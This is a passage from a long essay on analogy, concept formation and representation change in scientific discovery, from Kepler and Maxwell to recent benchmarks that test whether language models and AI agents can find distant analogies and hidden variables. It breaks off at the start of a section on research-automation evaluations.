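The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an influential account of analogy, *structure mapping*, in 1983. On this account, a person pairs each object in a familiar domain, the *source*, with one object in the domain they want to understand, the *target*. The objects can look nothing alike, but the relations between them must match. If the analogy pairs a with a′ and b with b′, then a relation R(a, b) in the source becomes R(a′, b′) in the target. In the comparison of the atom with the solar system, "the sun attracts the planet" becomes "the nucleus attracts the electron", and the sun's heat and color don't matter. People prefer analogies whose relations form a connected system of causes and effects, because they can use those connections to fill in what they don't know about the target.

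*Analogical Reasoning and Conceptual Change* (Gentner, Brem et al., 1997) traces one of Kepler's analogies through his books. By 1596 Kepler had noticed that the outer planets take longer to complete their orbits than their longer paths explain, so they must move more slowly. He reasoned that either each planet had its own soul that moved it, weaker in the outer planets, or a single soul in the sun moved them all and its influence weakened with distance. He chose the second explanation, and gradually came to describe the sun's influence as a force. To work out how this force behaved, he compared it with light.

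| Light from the sun | The sun's moving power | What Kepler did |
|---|---|---|
| Brightens the objects it reaches | Speeds up the planets it reaches | Matched two existing beliefs |
| Brightness falls with distance | Speed falls with distance | Matched two existing beliefs |
| Nobody can detect it until it hits something | Nobody can detect it until it meets a planet | Inferred this from light |
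| Thins out as it spreads, but none is lost | Thins out as it spreads, but none is lost | Inferred this from light |
| Lights up a surface at once | Takes time to move a planet | Explained the difference |
| Opaque bodies block it | Eclipses do not stop the planets | Concluded that the power is not light |
| Weakens with the square of the distance | Weakens in simple proportion to distance | Explained the difference |

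The inference about detection answered an obvious objection, that a power cannot act across apparently empty space. Light seemed to do just that.

Kepler then had to deal with the ways the comparison failed. He thought light lit up the planets instantly, whereas the moving power took time to shift them. To explain the difference, he separated how each one travels from how it acts. Both travel instantly, he argued, but light acts only on a planet's surface, while the moving power has to act on its whole body.

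The mismatch over distance was more serious. If an amount of light L spreads over a sphere of radius r, its concentration is L/(4πr²), so it falls with the square of the distance. Kepler mistakenly believed that a planet's speed was proportional to the force pushing it along, which required a force that fell as 1/r. He altered the analogy to fit this theory, arguing that the moving power spreads out only in a plane, so that an amount L would be shared around a circle and have a concentration of L/(2πr). The sun actually pulls the planets inwards rather than pushing them along their orbits, and this pull weakens with the square of the distance, as light does.

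Gentner and colleagues gave a computer program descriptions of Kepler's beliefs about light and the moving power, and it produced much the same inferences as he did. But they had chosen the relevant beliefs and written them in matching terms, much as BACON's programmers chose its variables. The program therefore reproduced only *mapping* (working out what corresponds to what). A useful analogy also requires *retrieval* (thinking of a good source) beforehand and *testing* (finding out which of the resulting inferences are true) afterward.

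### The general and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) separated retrieval from mapping using a problem by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine only there.

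Some participants first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads, but small groups can pass safely, so he sends small groups down all the roads at once. The table shows how many participants then found the solution, counting partial versions.

| Preparation | Hint that a story might help? | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No story | No | 8% of 50 |
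| Attack on the fortress, available to reread | Yes | 76% of 47 |
| Parade at the fortress, available to reread | Yes | 49% of 45 |
| Attack story, memorised with two unrelated stories | Yes | 92% of 12 |
| Attack story, memorised with two unrelated stories | No | 20% of 15 |
| Attack story alone, memorised before the problem | No | 41% of 17 |
| Attack story alone, memorised after a first attempt | No | 35% of 20 |

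In the experiment with three stories, both groups remembered the attack story about equally well. The only difference was that one group was told that one of the stories might contain a hint. Eleven of the 12 people in that group solved the problem, compared with three of the 15 in the other group. Two of those three gave incomplete solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. The groups were small, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference. Most people could map the story onto the problem but did not think of doing so without being prompted.

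The mapping between the problems still mattered. In the parade story, the general sends small groups down all the roads so that the whole country can see them. His solution is the same as in the attack story, but his problem is much less like the doctor's, and the story helped fewer people. Reading about the attack also made participants less likely to suggest other solutions. Without a story, 28 per cent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2 per cent of those who had read about the attack.

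According to *Analogy* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, early studies found that people tend to remember cases that share surface features with the problem, though other researchers later disputed this. One of Gick and Holyoak's participants said the tumour had reminded him of an advertisement in which lasers from several angles mended a filament inside a light bulb without damaging the glass. Lasers are much more like medical rays than soldiers are. The setting can also act as a reminder. Needham and Begg (1991) report that people who had read two analogous stories used them without a hint in one study, but not in another where a new experimenter presented the problem in a different typeface.

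### Why biologists stay close to home

If distant analogies are hard to retrieve, scientists should rarely use them, and Dunbar's recordings of molecular biologists seem to confirm this. He counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings at four laboratories, and only two came from outside biology. The others compared an experiment with a similar experiment, or a gene with one in the same or another organism. The biologists used these near analogies to fix problems with experiments and form hypotheses, and used the distant ones mainly to explain things.

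Difficulty recalling distant analogies is only one possible reason people rely on close ones. Close analogies may also give better grounds for inference. A biologist who wants to know what a gene does has good reason to look at a similar gene in yeast, because common ancestry often gives the two genes the same function. A military campaign offers no such grounds. In a later experiment, Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar asked people to invent analogies for a government's budget deficit, and most of the analogies came from areas other than politics and economics. People can therefore think of distant sources when they can draw on their whole memory, whereas Gick and Holyoak's task was harder because it required recalling one particular story.

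The usefulness of near analogies probably better explains what Dunbar saw, since his scientists were mostly solving well-defined problems within an accepted framework. His count is therefore limited evidence about paradigm-inventing research, where a near analogy may not be available. Kepler, for example, could not have compared the sun's moving power with a similar force in another solar system.

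### Linking separate literatures

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed that a systematic search could connect two fields whose researchers did not read each other's work. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers tighten, reported that patients' blood was unusually thick and its platelets clumped easily. Papers on fish oil reported that it made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. Hardly any paper cited both literatures. Swanson reasoned that if the state of the blood affects Raynaud's, fish oil might help patients. In a 1989 trial with 32 patients, it delayed attacks in those with the primary form of the syndrome but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease.

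Swanson first did this with ordinary database searches, and later built a program with Neil Smalheiser that lists the terms two literatures share. The method automates retrieval, but a person still has to pick the promising links from a long list. It also doesn't map structure. It relies on terms such as "blood viscosity" that mean the same thing in both literatures, so it would not connect a tumour with a fortress.

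Studies suggest that papers citing unusual combinations of sources are often cited more themselves. *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites two large studies. Vincent Larivière and colleagues examined 9.2 million papers and found that those citing the least related areas together received 72 per cent more citations than average. Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million and found that papers were nearly twice as likely to be highly cited if they combined mostly conventional sources with a few that researchers rarely cite together.

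These correlations do not show that distance makes a paper better. A paper that draws on several fields can also attract citations from more fields, and reference lists do not record what gave scientists their ideas. In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found that papers with new combinations of sources varied more in their impact and took longer to gain recognition. Unusual combinations therefore seem risky, and in Uzzi's data the papers most likely to have high impact used mostly conventional combinations.

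### Do language models reason by analogy?

The first argument about analogy in language models was about mapping. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver must change "i j k l" in the same way, giving "i j k m". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell replied in 2024 that the model might be matching familiar patterns. When they scrambled the alphabet and stated the new order, people did nearly as well as before, but GPT models did much worse. Webb and colleagues answered that scrambled alphabets require counting positions, which is a separate weakness of the models, and that GPT-4 performed about as well as people when it could write and run code. The exchange showed that those models relied on familiar material, but it did not show that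 they were unable to identify the relation.

*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests more distant mappings. Its 200 puzzles show coloured grids before and after a change that represents something from the real world, such as ice melting on contact with hot water. The solver must infer the rule and draw the next grid. Students solved 58 per cent of the puzzles in one attempt, while GPT-5.2 solved 48 per cent with 12 attempts at each. Both people and models tended to do better when they had identified the intended analogy. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, so newer models may have closed the gap. The puzzles don't test retrieval from a scientific literature, because the solver needs to recall only a familiar object or process.

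Jung and colleagues come closer to that. They collected 1,300 cases in which a paper published between 2010 and 2025 borrowed an idea from work on another topic. For example, the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, drew on a physics paper about driving a system from one equilibrium to another. For each case, they described the problem without the borrowed idea and asked AI systems to rank 151 earlier papers, made up of the source and 150 others that looked relevant but would not have helped.

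| System | Source ranked in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Random order | 7% |
| Keyword search | 16% |
| Best existing search tools | 26% |
| Keyword search, with the query rewritten by a language model | 44% |
| Best search tool trained on similar cases | 70% |
| Language model comparing the candidates | 81% |

Ordinary search tools mostly look for similar subject matter, so they tend to miss analogies between different subjects, as Gick and Holyoak's participants did. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) compares people's reliance on surface features to language models' reliance on misleading correlations. A language model does far better when it can examine the candidate papers, but this requires someone to have already included the right paper among them.

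The rewritten queries are better evidence about a model's own recall. In the most successful version, the model wrote an imaginary passage answering the query, and the search used the passage's words. This could improve the search only if those words were closer to the source's language than the original query was. But the model may have read the paper that made the connection, and so remembered the analogy rather than found it. The same problem affects the 81 per cent. Jung and colleagues also set a low bar for an analogy, requiring only two matched objects and one shared relation, while Kepler's comparison had a whole system of shared relations.

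### What models propose without a hint

Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, gave three language models 50 biomedical problems and asked for solutions in three ways, with different amounts of prompting. Another language model then searched the literature and judged whether each solution was new.

| Model | Asked for a solution | Told to look in other fields | Made to build an analogy first |
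|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% new | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 27.2% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 37.9% | 68.8% |

Like Gick and Holyoak's participants, the models had the relevant knowledge but seldom used it until a prompt told them to. Even when told to look to other fields, they typically drew on only seven or eight across 150 proposals for a problem. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, found the same narrowness with everyday sentences. When they asked ten models for ten diverse analogies, the answers fell into about two groups on average.

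Shen, Druckmann and Zou also tested one promising analogy for each of four problems. In one case, the model compared short strands of genetic material with chess. The effect of a genetic motif depends on its position, just as a chess piece is worth more on some squares than on others. Adding position values to a simple statistical model improved its predictions in 11 of 12 comparisons. This shows that a distant analogy from a model can be useful, but not how often, because the researchers tested only proposals that already looked promising. In the chess case, the scientists who made the data set had already pointed out that some models could not use information about position, so the analogy supplied a technique for addressing a known weakness.

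### The "alien space" method

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, a paper first released in March, tried to find directions that make sense but that researchers are unlikely to think of. They worked with 16,068 papers about language models:

1. A language model broke each paper into short statements of its methods, and a program grouped similar statements into 273 reusable ideas.
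2. A small neural network learned which ideas appear together in real papers. Its *coherence* score for a set of n ideas is the average log probability it gives each idea after seeing the ones before it: C = (1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).
3. A second network compared the set with the past work of 39,791 researchers. The set is *available* if a group of them has worked on similar things.
4. The program scored all 3.35 million sets of three ideas, and Claude Opus 4.7 turned the best ones into research proposals.

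The final score combines coherence with unavailability:

F = (1 − β)z_C + βz_U

Here z_C and z_U are the numbers of standard deviations a set is above average in coherence and unavailability, and β was 0.7. A set one standard deviation above average in coherence and two in unavailability scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. A set three above average in coherence but average in unavailability scores 0.9.

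The method produced varied ideas, but variety alone is easy to get. Its 300 proposals were equivalent to about 225 completely different ones, while random choice reached 250. Claude reached 198 when it could see its whole list, and 57 when it chose the ideas in 300 separate requests.

The quality of the proposals is harder to judge. Ten human raters gave the method's proposals and Claude's the same average score, 4.03, compared with 3.75 for random combinations and 3.68 for Gemini's proposals. Each average covers only ten proposals. Claude also wrote up every combination, and may have made even the random ones sound sensible. An automated system then ran experiments on the proposals, and GPT-5.5 compared the resulting reports. Random combinations did clearly worse in that comparison, but the method's lead over Claude was small.

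Artiles and colleagues also trained a version on papers from before 2025 and checked its predictions against papers from that year. Ranked by coherence alone, its top 10,000 sets included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Most of those 762 had occurred together before. Of the 1,411 combinations that were new, it found 29, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Giving unavailability a weight of 0.4 raised this to 40, but at a weight of 0.9 it found none of the 2025 combinations.

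This test is good evidence for the coherence score. It cannot properly validate the search for unavailable ideas, because a direction that researchers are unlikely to think of should not appear in their papers a year later. The method also draws all its ideas from one field and does not map relations between them. Dunbar would classify its combinations as near. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only recombine existing concepts. Two of these researchers co-founded a company that develops research-discovery tools.

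### Does having read everything help?

Having information in memory does not ensure that a problem will bring it to mind. Gick and Holyoak's participants had memorised the story they needed minutes earlier, yet many did not use it. Language models' narrow proposals suggest that they have the same difficulty. Distant analogy may therefore be hard for them even though they have read about nearly every field, while a human scientist knows only one or two well.

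Models have one advantage in that a developer can add the hint to every prompt. Shen, Druckmann and Zou's method costs about two cents per problem. However, Gick and Holyoak's hint narrowed the choice to three stories, while an instruction to search all of science leaves millions of candidates. Jung and colleagues' language model usually ranked the right paper in the top ten of 151, or roughly the top 7 per cent, which in a library of a million papers would be 70,000. That figure exaggerates the difficulty, because most papers in a library would be easier to rule out than the 150 wrong papers in the test, but selection would still be a large part of the work.

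*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) objects that requiring AI to make distant analogies sets the bar at "Olympic heights", since most people fail at them too. This is a fair objection to using them as a test of general intelligence. It is a weaker objection to using them as a test for paradigm-inventing research, because most people never do that either.

Kepler's work shows what it takes to select and test an analogy. He compared the sun's power to light. He also considered smells and the heat of a furnace, but rejected them because a smell uses up the substance it comes from and heat fills the space between the furnace and what it warms. A language model could quickly list all three comparisons, but choosing light required knowing which differences mattered. Kepler could not find out that light's inverse-square law also applied to the sun's pull, because that required a better theory of motion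 than he had.

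## Forming new concepts and representations

Kepler lacked a better theory of motion partly because he lacked the concepts for one. He thought a planet needs a constant push to keep moving, whereas in Newton's theory a body keeps its speed and direction unless a force changes them. Comparing the sun's power with light could not have led Kepler to Newton's idea, because an analogy relates concepts a person already has, and he needed a different concept of force. Inventing a framework can therefore require a new *representation*, meaning new variables, objects or relations for stating the problem.

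### What changes when a framework changes

In *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992), the philosopher Paul Thagard ranked nine kinds of conceptual change by how much they disturb what scientists already believe. The mildest is learning of one more instance, such as another metal that gains weight when roasted. The table gives simplified versions of some of the more serious kinds.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
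| Add a concept | Chemists accept oxygen as a distinct substance |
| Split a concept | Black separates the amount of heat in a body from its temperature |
| Merge concepts | Newton drops Aristotle's distinction between natural and forced motion |
| Move something to another category | Copernicus makes the Earth a planet |
| Change the principle of classification | Darwin groups species by common descent |

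Lavoisier's theory added oxygen to the list of substances and made chemists revise much of what they believed about which substances contain which. They had thought that a metal was a compound of its calx and phlogiston. In Lavoisier's theory, the metal was simple and the calx was a compound of metal and oxygen. Thagard thought revolutions typically involve reorganisations like this. He ranked a new principle of classification as the most radical change, because it alters what it means for two things to be of the same kind.

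Thagard's ranking compares a science before and after a change, but is less informative about how people get from one to the other. He suggested that people often form new concepts by combining old ones, such as "sound" and "wave" to form "sound wave". It is harder to see which two concepts Darwin could have combined to get a new principle of classification.

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden drew a related distinction between exploring a *conceptual space* and transforming it. A conceptual space is the set of ideas that a style of thinking allows. Exploring it means finding a new idea that the existing rules permit, while transforming it means changing a rule so that previously impossible ideas become possible. One of Boden's examples of transformation is August Kekulé's 1865 proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring, when chemists had been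 thinking of open chains.

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins pointed out in 2006 that transformation can also count as exploration of a larger space of possible rules. Whether Kekulé explored or transformed therefore depends on which space one means, and nobody can list the rules chemists were following in 1865. The distinction is much clearer for a computer program that must write its ideas in a fixed language, because the language defines exactly which ideas are possible.

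### Maxwell's vortices

Nancy Nersessian, a cognitive scientist, worked out in *Creating Scientific Concepts* (2008) how Maxwell could have reached a concept that did not yet exist. As Aguilar and Aguirre explain, Nersessian's method treats scientists' notebooks, letters, drafts and papers as evidence of how they think. Michael Faraday had pictured magnetism as lines of force running through space. Maxwell wanted a mathematical theory in which the space between two magnets transmits the force, and built it up in stages:

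1. In 1861 he reasoned that the lines behave as if they pull along their length and push each other apart sideways. A fluid full of spinning vortices, with their axes along the lines, would do the same, because a spinning vortex bulges outwards and shortens.
2. Neighbouring vortices spin in the same direction, so their surfaces would grind against each other. Engineers avoid this in machines by putting an idle wheel between two gears. Maxwell put layers of small rolling particles between the vortices.
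3. The particles turned out to behave like electricity. When they flow, they make the surrounding vortices spin, just as a current produces magnetism. When a vortex changes speed, it pushes the particles along, just as a changing magnetic field produces a current.
4. In 1862 he made the vortices elastic to account for static electricity. Waves can travel through an elastic material at a speed equal to the square root of its elasticity divided by its density. Using electrical measurements, Maxwell calculated a speed of about 310,700 kilometres per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light as about 314,900, so Maxwell concluded that light is a wave in the same medium.
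5. By 1865 he had derived his equations from general principles of energy and motion, without the vortices or the particles.

Gentner's account of analogy assumes that the source already exists, as Kepler's knowledge of light did. Nersessian argues that Maxwell had to build his source, a mechanical model, because no known machine worked the way he needed. He changed the model each time it conflicted with something he knew about electricity, magnetism or mechanics. Eventually he dropped the model's parts but kept the relations between them, which left him with the concept of a field, a state of space that stores energy and can change from point to point.

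Some critics doubt that the model contributed this much. Duhem found a mistake in the elasticity formula that Maxwell used to calculate the speed of waves in the model, and accused him of forcing the result to match the speed of light. Maxwell wrote in an 1861 letter that he had worked out the equations before he knew how close the two speeds were, although we have only his word for it. Even if Duhem was right, his accusation concerns only the fourth stage. Maxwell introduced the rolling particles to stop the vortices grinding against each other, and this led him to the link with electric currents, which is good evidence that he was learning from the model.

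### The checkerboard with missing corners

*In Search of Insight* (1990), by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, studies a change of representation in the laboratory. It uses a puzzle about a checkerboard, whose 64 squares can be covered by 32 dominoes if each covers two neighbouring squares. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain after two diagonally opposite corners are cut off.

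Most people start by trying to arrange the dominoes. One graduate student spent 18 hours and filled 61 pages with notes without solving the problem. The solution is easy for someone who counts colours instead of thinking about positions. The two removed squares are opposite corners, which have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, and the covering is impossible.

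Kaplan and Simon gave people different versions of the board and found that those with a blank board struggled most. Those whose squares were labelled "bread" and "butter" did best, probably because the words drew attention to the pairing, whereas people are used to ignoring the colours of a checkerboard. Successful solvers also tended to notice that their failed attempts always left two squares of the same colour. Kaplan and Simon concluded that people search for a new representation much as they search for a solution, using cues and heuristics such as looking for what stays the same.

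The experiment supports Simon's view that insight can be ordinary problem solving. But the solvers only had to pay attention to a property they already understood, and Kaplan and Simon had marked it on most of the boards. Maxwell had no such markings to guide him to the concept of a field.

### Writing down the rules of concept formation

Aguilar and Aguirre have tried to state some of the steps in forming concepts precisely enough for a computer to carry them out. They use *type theory*, a branch of logic in which every object has a type and rules determine how types combine. For example, an answer to "What time is it?" must be of the type "time", even if it is wrong. They give rules for distinguishing two concepts, carrying a property over to a new concept, and changing a concept.

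They apply these rules to Einstein's discovery that time is relative, which they describe as swapping an assumption with a conclusion. Suppose that a flash of light travels a distance d in time t according to one observer, and a different distance d′ in time t′ according to another who is moving. The two ways of reasoning are:

- Before Einstein: time is the same for everyone (t = t′), so the observers measure different speeds of light (d/t ≠ d′/t′).
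- Einstein: the speed of light is the same for everyone (d/t = d′/t′), so the observers measure different times (t ≠ t′).

Aguilar and Aguirre also wrote a program that reproduces the reasoning, which shows that a famous conceptual change can follow from a simple rule once someone has set out the right concepts. However, they chose those concepts knowing Einstein's conclusion, much as STAHLp's programmers chose what information about mercury to give it. The rule also doesn't explain the hard decision, which was to give up universal time instead of the constant speed of light.

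*Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would make such decisions by trial and error. It would try out temporary axioms, work out their consequences and revise the axioms when it found a contradiction, whereas today's proof-checking programs verify what follows from fixed axioms. The system is only a proposal, and like BACON it would need someone to choose a language for the axioms.

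### Making AI agents choose the variables

Most tests of automated discovery provide the variables, as BACON's programmers did. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), a test released in November, leaves much more for the agent to decide. The name comes from *ansatz*, the form physicists assume for a model before working out its numbers.

UNSATZ contains 80 simulated systems, generated at random so that no model can have read about them. In one, the agent learns that it can measure two populations, set the supply of a nutrient and run experiments. It does not learn that each population lives on a hidden resource that the other one depletes, so that they compete only through these resources. Most of the systems have this form:

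- rate of change of x = f(x, z, u)
- rate of change of z = g(x, z, u)
- y = h(x, z) + noise

Here x stands for quantities that experiments can set or disturb, such as the populations, and z for hidden ones, such as the resources. The experimenter controls u, and y is what the instruments show. The agent has to work out the functions f, g and h, including how many hidden quantities there are. An investigation goes as follows:

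1. The agent buys experiments from a limited budget. It can, for instance, hold one population fixed or suddenly increase it.
2. It writes a candidate model in a small programming language.
3. A separate fitting program, the same for every agent, finds the coefficients that best match the data.
4. The agent revises the model or buys more experiments, and eventually submits a final version.
5. The scoring program compares the model's predictions with experiments the agent never saw. Some start from conditions outside the usual range, some involve new interventions and some run up to ten times longer than a standard experiment.

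For systems without randomness, a model passes if its error is less than a tenth of the system's variation, even on the hardest group of hidden experiments. A formula that only fits the agent's data will usually fail. In one ecology problem, a small DeepSeek model revised its formula and cut the error on its own data by 76 per cent, but the error on the hidden experiments rose from 0.29 to 126.

Nine language models solved between 21 and 60 per cent of the 80 systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 48, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and none of the others solved more than 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, GPT-6 Astra solved 39, while a group of older equation-finding methods together solved 14.

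Because the fitting program is separate, Ji and colleagues could find out why the agents failed. They fitted the true model, with its coefficients left blank, to the data from each of the 490 failed investigations. In 55 per cent of cases the result passed the hidden tests, so the agent had collected adequate data but had not found the right structure. In another 37 per cent the true model passed only if the fitting program started from the correct coefficients. The data were inadequate in 9 per cent.

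Hidden quantities were only part of the difficulty. When Ji and colleagues repeated 18 of the problems with every hidden quantity measured, four agents succeeded in 17 of 72 attempts, up from 8. In the original versions, final models with the correct number of hidden quantities passed about 12 per cent of the time, no more often than the rest. In a network of twelve connected parts, GPT-6 Astra and the DeepSeek model both identified all sixteen connections, but DeepSeek assumed that each connection had a proportional effect, and its error was ten times as large as Astra's. The agents were therefore better at identifying what a system contains than at working out how it behaves.

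This result probably understates how hard it is to discover a hidden quantity in real science. In many of the problems, agents could pay for a measurement that gave the exact value of a hidden quantity or showed that none remained to be found. Lavoisier had no measurement that could show how many unknown gases were in the air.

### Reusing a discovery, and the limits of a fixed language

A good concept should help with more than one problem. Ji and colleagues tested this by building pairs of systems that shared a mechanism, such as the same type of interaction between different variables. Agents with a correct model of the first system solved the second in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. On similar systems that lacked the shared mechanism, the figures were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64, so the benefit came from the mechanism.

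In 36 of those 42 attempts, however, Ji and colleagues had supplied the correct model. Agents that started with a model from their own earlier investigation solved 6 of 35 second systems, barely more than the 4 of 35 that agents starting from nothing solved. The agents' own first models were usually wrong. In the six cases where an agent's own model was right, the agent solved the second system five times, though agents starting from nothing solved two of the same six. The agents can reuse a good idea, but these results are weak evidence that they often produce one.

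UNSATZ gives agents more freedom than the altered-law worlds in which researchers modify a known formula, but its language still limits what agents can invent. Every model must consist of quantities and equations built from a fixed list of functions, such as powers, exponentials and sines. The language can always express the true model. Ji and colleagues need this restriction to tell a bad idea from one the agent could not write down. In Boden's terms, the agents explore a very large space but cannot transform it. For example, an agent can add a hidden resource but cannot propose that time passes differently for different observers, because the language has a single clock.

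An agent can also pass without finding the concepts used to generate the data. Of the 230 final models that passed, 224 used different terms from the true model, and 25 had a different number of hidden quantities. Accepting them is reasonable, since different formulas can describe the same behaviour. But Lorentz and Einstein also predicted the same experimental results at first, so both would have received full marks on UNSATZ.

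### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

The gap between predicting and understanding is largest in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (July 2025). Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then asked whether it had learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between a sun and a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

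To find out, they trained the network further on examples of forces and had it predict others. A second program searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance has no effect. The network seemed to be using separate rules of thumb for different cases instead of one law.

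The main test was partly unfair. A light planet's orbit does not depend on the planet's mass, so the network could not infer the strength of the force from the orbit, whereas the comparison method received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose masses can be inferred from their movements. The network still produced a wrong law, so missing information does not fully explain the failure.

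*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how space was represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with no information about which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

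With 100 past positions, the network's internal activity accurately encoded the size and shape of the planet's ellipse. With only two, it accurately encoded the gravitational force. The reason is visible in Newton's law, which gives approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position − (Δt)² GM r/|r|³

Here Δt is the time between positions and r is the current position relative to the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last gives the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions has to calculate that pull to predict well, but one given a hundred can fit an ellipse. The ellipse gave better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

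Liu and colleagues showed that a general-purpose network can represent a force, but they supplied much of the insight themselves. They decided that only the most recent motion should matter, which is a large part of Newton's framework. They also gave every sun the same mass, so the network did not have to learn that mass affects gravity. They found the force inside the network only because they knew to look for it. Vafa and colleagues had already warned that a network can contain information without using it for new tasks, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the Vafa group's test on new tasks.

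Neither result applies directly to current language models, which have been trained on text about Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, giving them a planet's positions and a few force values without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The recent results on altered laws suggest that newer models would do better, because they can propose a formula and check it with code.

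### Is a new equation different from a new framework?

Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into three categories and argue that AI has made only two of them.

| Category | Made by people | Made by AI |
|---|---|---|
| A. New solution or capability | The transistor | Predicting how proteins fold |
| B. New equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
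| C. New mathematical framework or principle | Calculus, field theory | ? |

They say that the categories overlap, but the line between B and C is even less clear than that suggests. They put the Standard Model in B, although elsewhere they group it with relativity as a theory based on principles. They also put the Ginzburg–Landau theory of superconductivity in B, although it changed the representation by describing superconductors with a new variable. Ohm's law and the Joule–Lenz law would presumably both go in B, although only Ohm's law required physicists to change their concepts.

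Even category A includes changes of representation. Shalyt and colleagues put Robert Laughlin's 1983 explanation of the fractional quantum Hall effect there because it was a solution within quantum mechanics. In *Is Physics Dead?*, Sous (2026) says the hardest thing in physics is finding a simplification that keeps only what matters, and uses Laughlin's work as an example. Nobody could calculate the behaviour of so many interacting electrons directly, so Laughlin guessed a form for their joint state. Sous's other example is Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher's work on phase transitions. They treated the number of dimensions of space as a variable, solved the problem in slightly fewer than four dimensions and extended the answer to three.

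So it makes more sense to distinguish discoveries by whether other scientists need a new concept to understand and use them, because the distinction fails if it depends on what a discovery looks like on paper. Thagard asks this question, and it is close to the working definition of paradigm-inventing research. By that standard, scientists need a new concept for the Ginzburg–Landau theory and for field theory, but not for Kepler's third law.

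Redrawing the line does not fill the empty cell. The AI discoveries that Shalyt and colleagues list for physics are predictions, formulas and calculations in terms that physicists already had. High scores on physics problems would not fill the cell either. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 98 per cent of 50 unpublished research-level problems, but those problems had definite answers that experts could already work out. Mathematical proofs are a better place to look for new concepts, because a proof can introduce one while answering a question that someone else posed.

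AI can also contribute to a new framework without inventing it. Shalyt and colleagues give conservative matrix fields as an example of category C. This structure unifies many formulas for constants such as π. A team that included Ido Kaminer, one of Shalyt's coauthors, found it by studying many formulas that a computer search had produced. Those formulas belong in category A or B, but the team's framework, which belongs in C, depended on them.

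The cell may also be empty because Shalyt and colleagues require that a new principle has been used successfully, which can take decades in physics. Чанг (2026), in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, quotes the physicist Marcela Carena as saying that a theory can be entirely consistent and still fail to describe nature. An AI system could therefore propose a good framework for quantum gravity that nobody would be able to confirm.

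Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing AI systems in artificial worlds whose laws the experimenter knows. If AI could invent simple theories there but not in real physics, the obstacle might be a lack of new evidence rather than ability. UNSATZ is a start on such a test, but it would need worlds with laws that the agent's language cannot yet express, and a way for the agent to extend that language.

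## What tests of automated AI research measure

UNSATZ is unusual in leaving agents to choose many of their own variables. Most *research-automation evaluations*, or tests of how well an AI system does research, come from machine learning, where an agent can run an experiment on a computer and have the result within hours. AI companies and forecasters use these tests to judge how soon AI could take over AI research. A high score might mean that a system could do everything a researcher does, including inventing new frameworks, or only that it is good at engineering once someone else has defined the problem. Asking who supplied the problem, the score, the representation and the feedback in each test helps tell these apart, because an agent can't show that it can supply something the test's designers have already supplied.

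### Three early benchmarks

In 2024 Jun Shern Chan and colleagues at OpenAI released MLE-bench, which consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a data set. The best AI agent they tested did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9 per cent of the competitions. The organisers of each competition had chosen the data, what to predict and how to score the predictions, so the agents never had to decide what was worth predicting.

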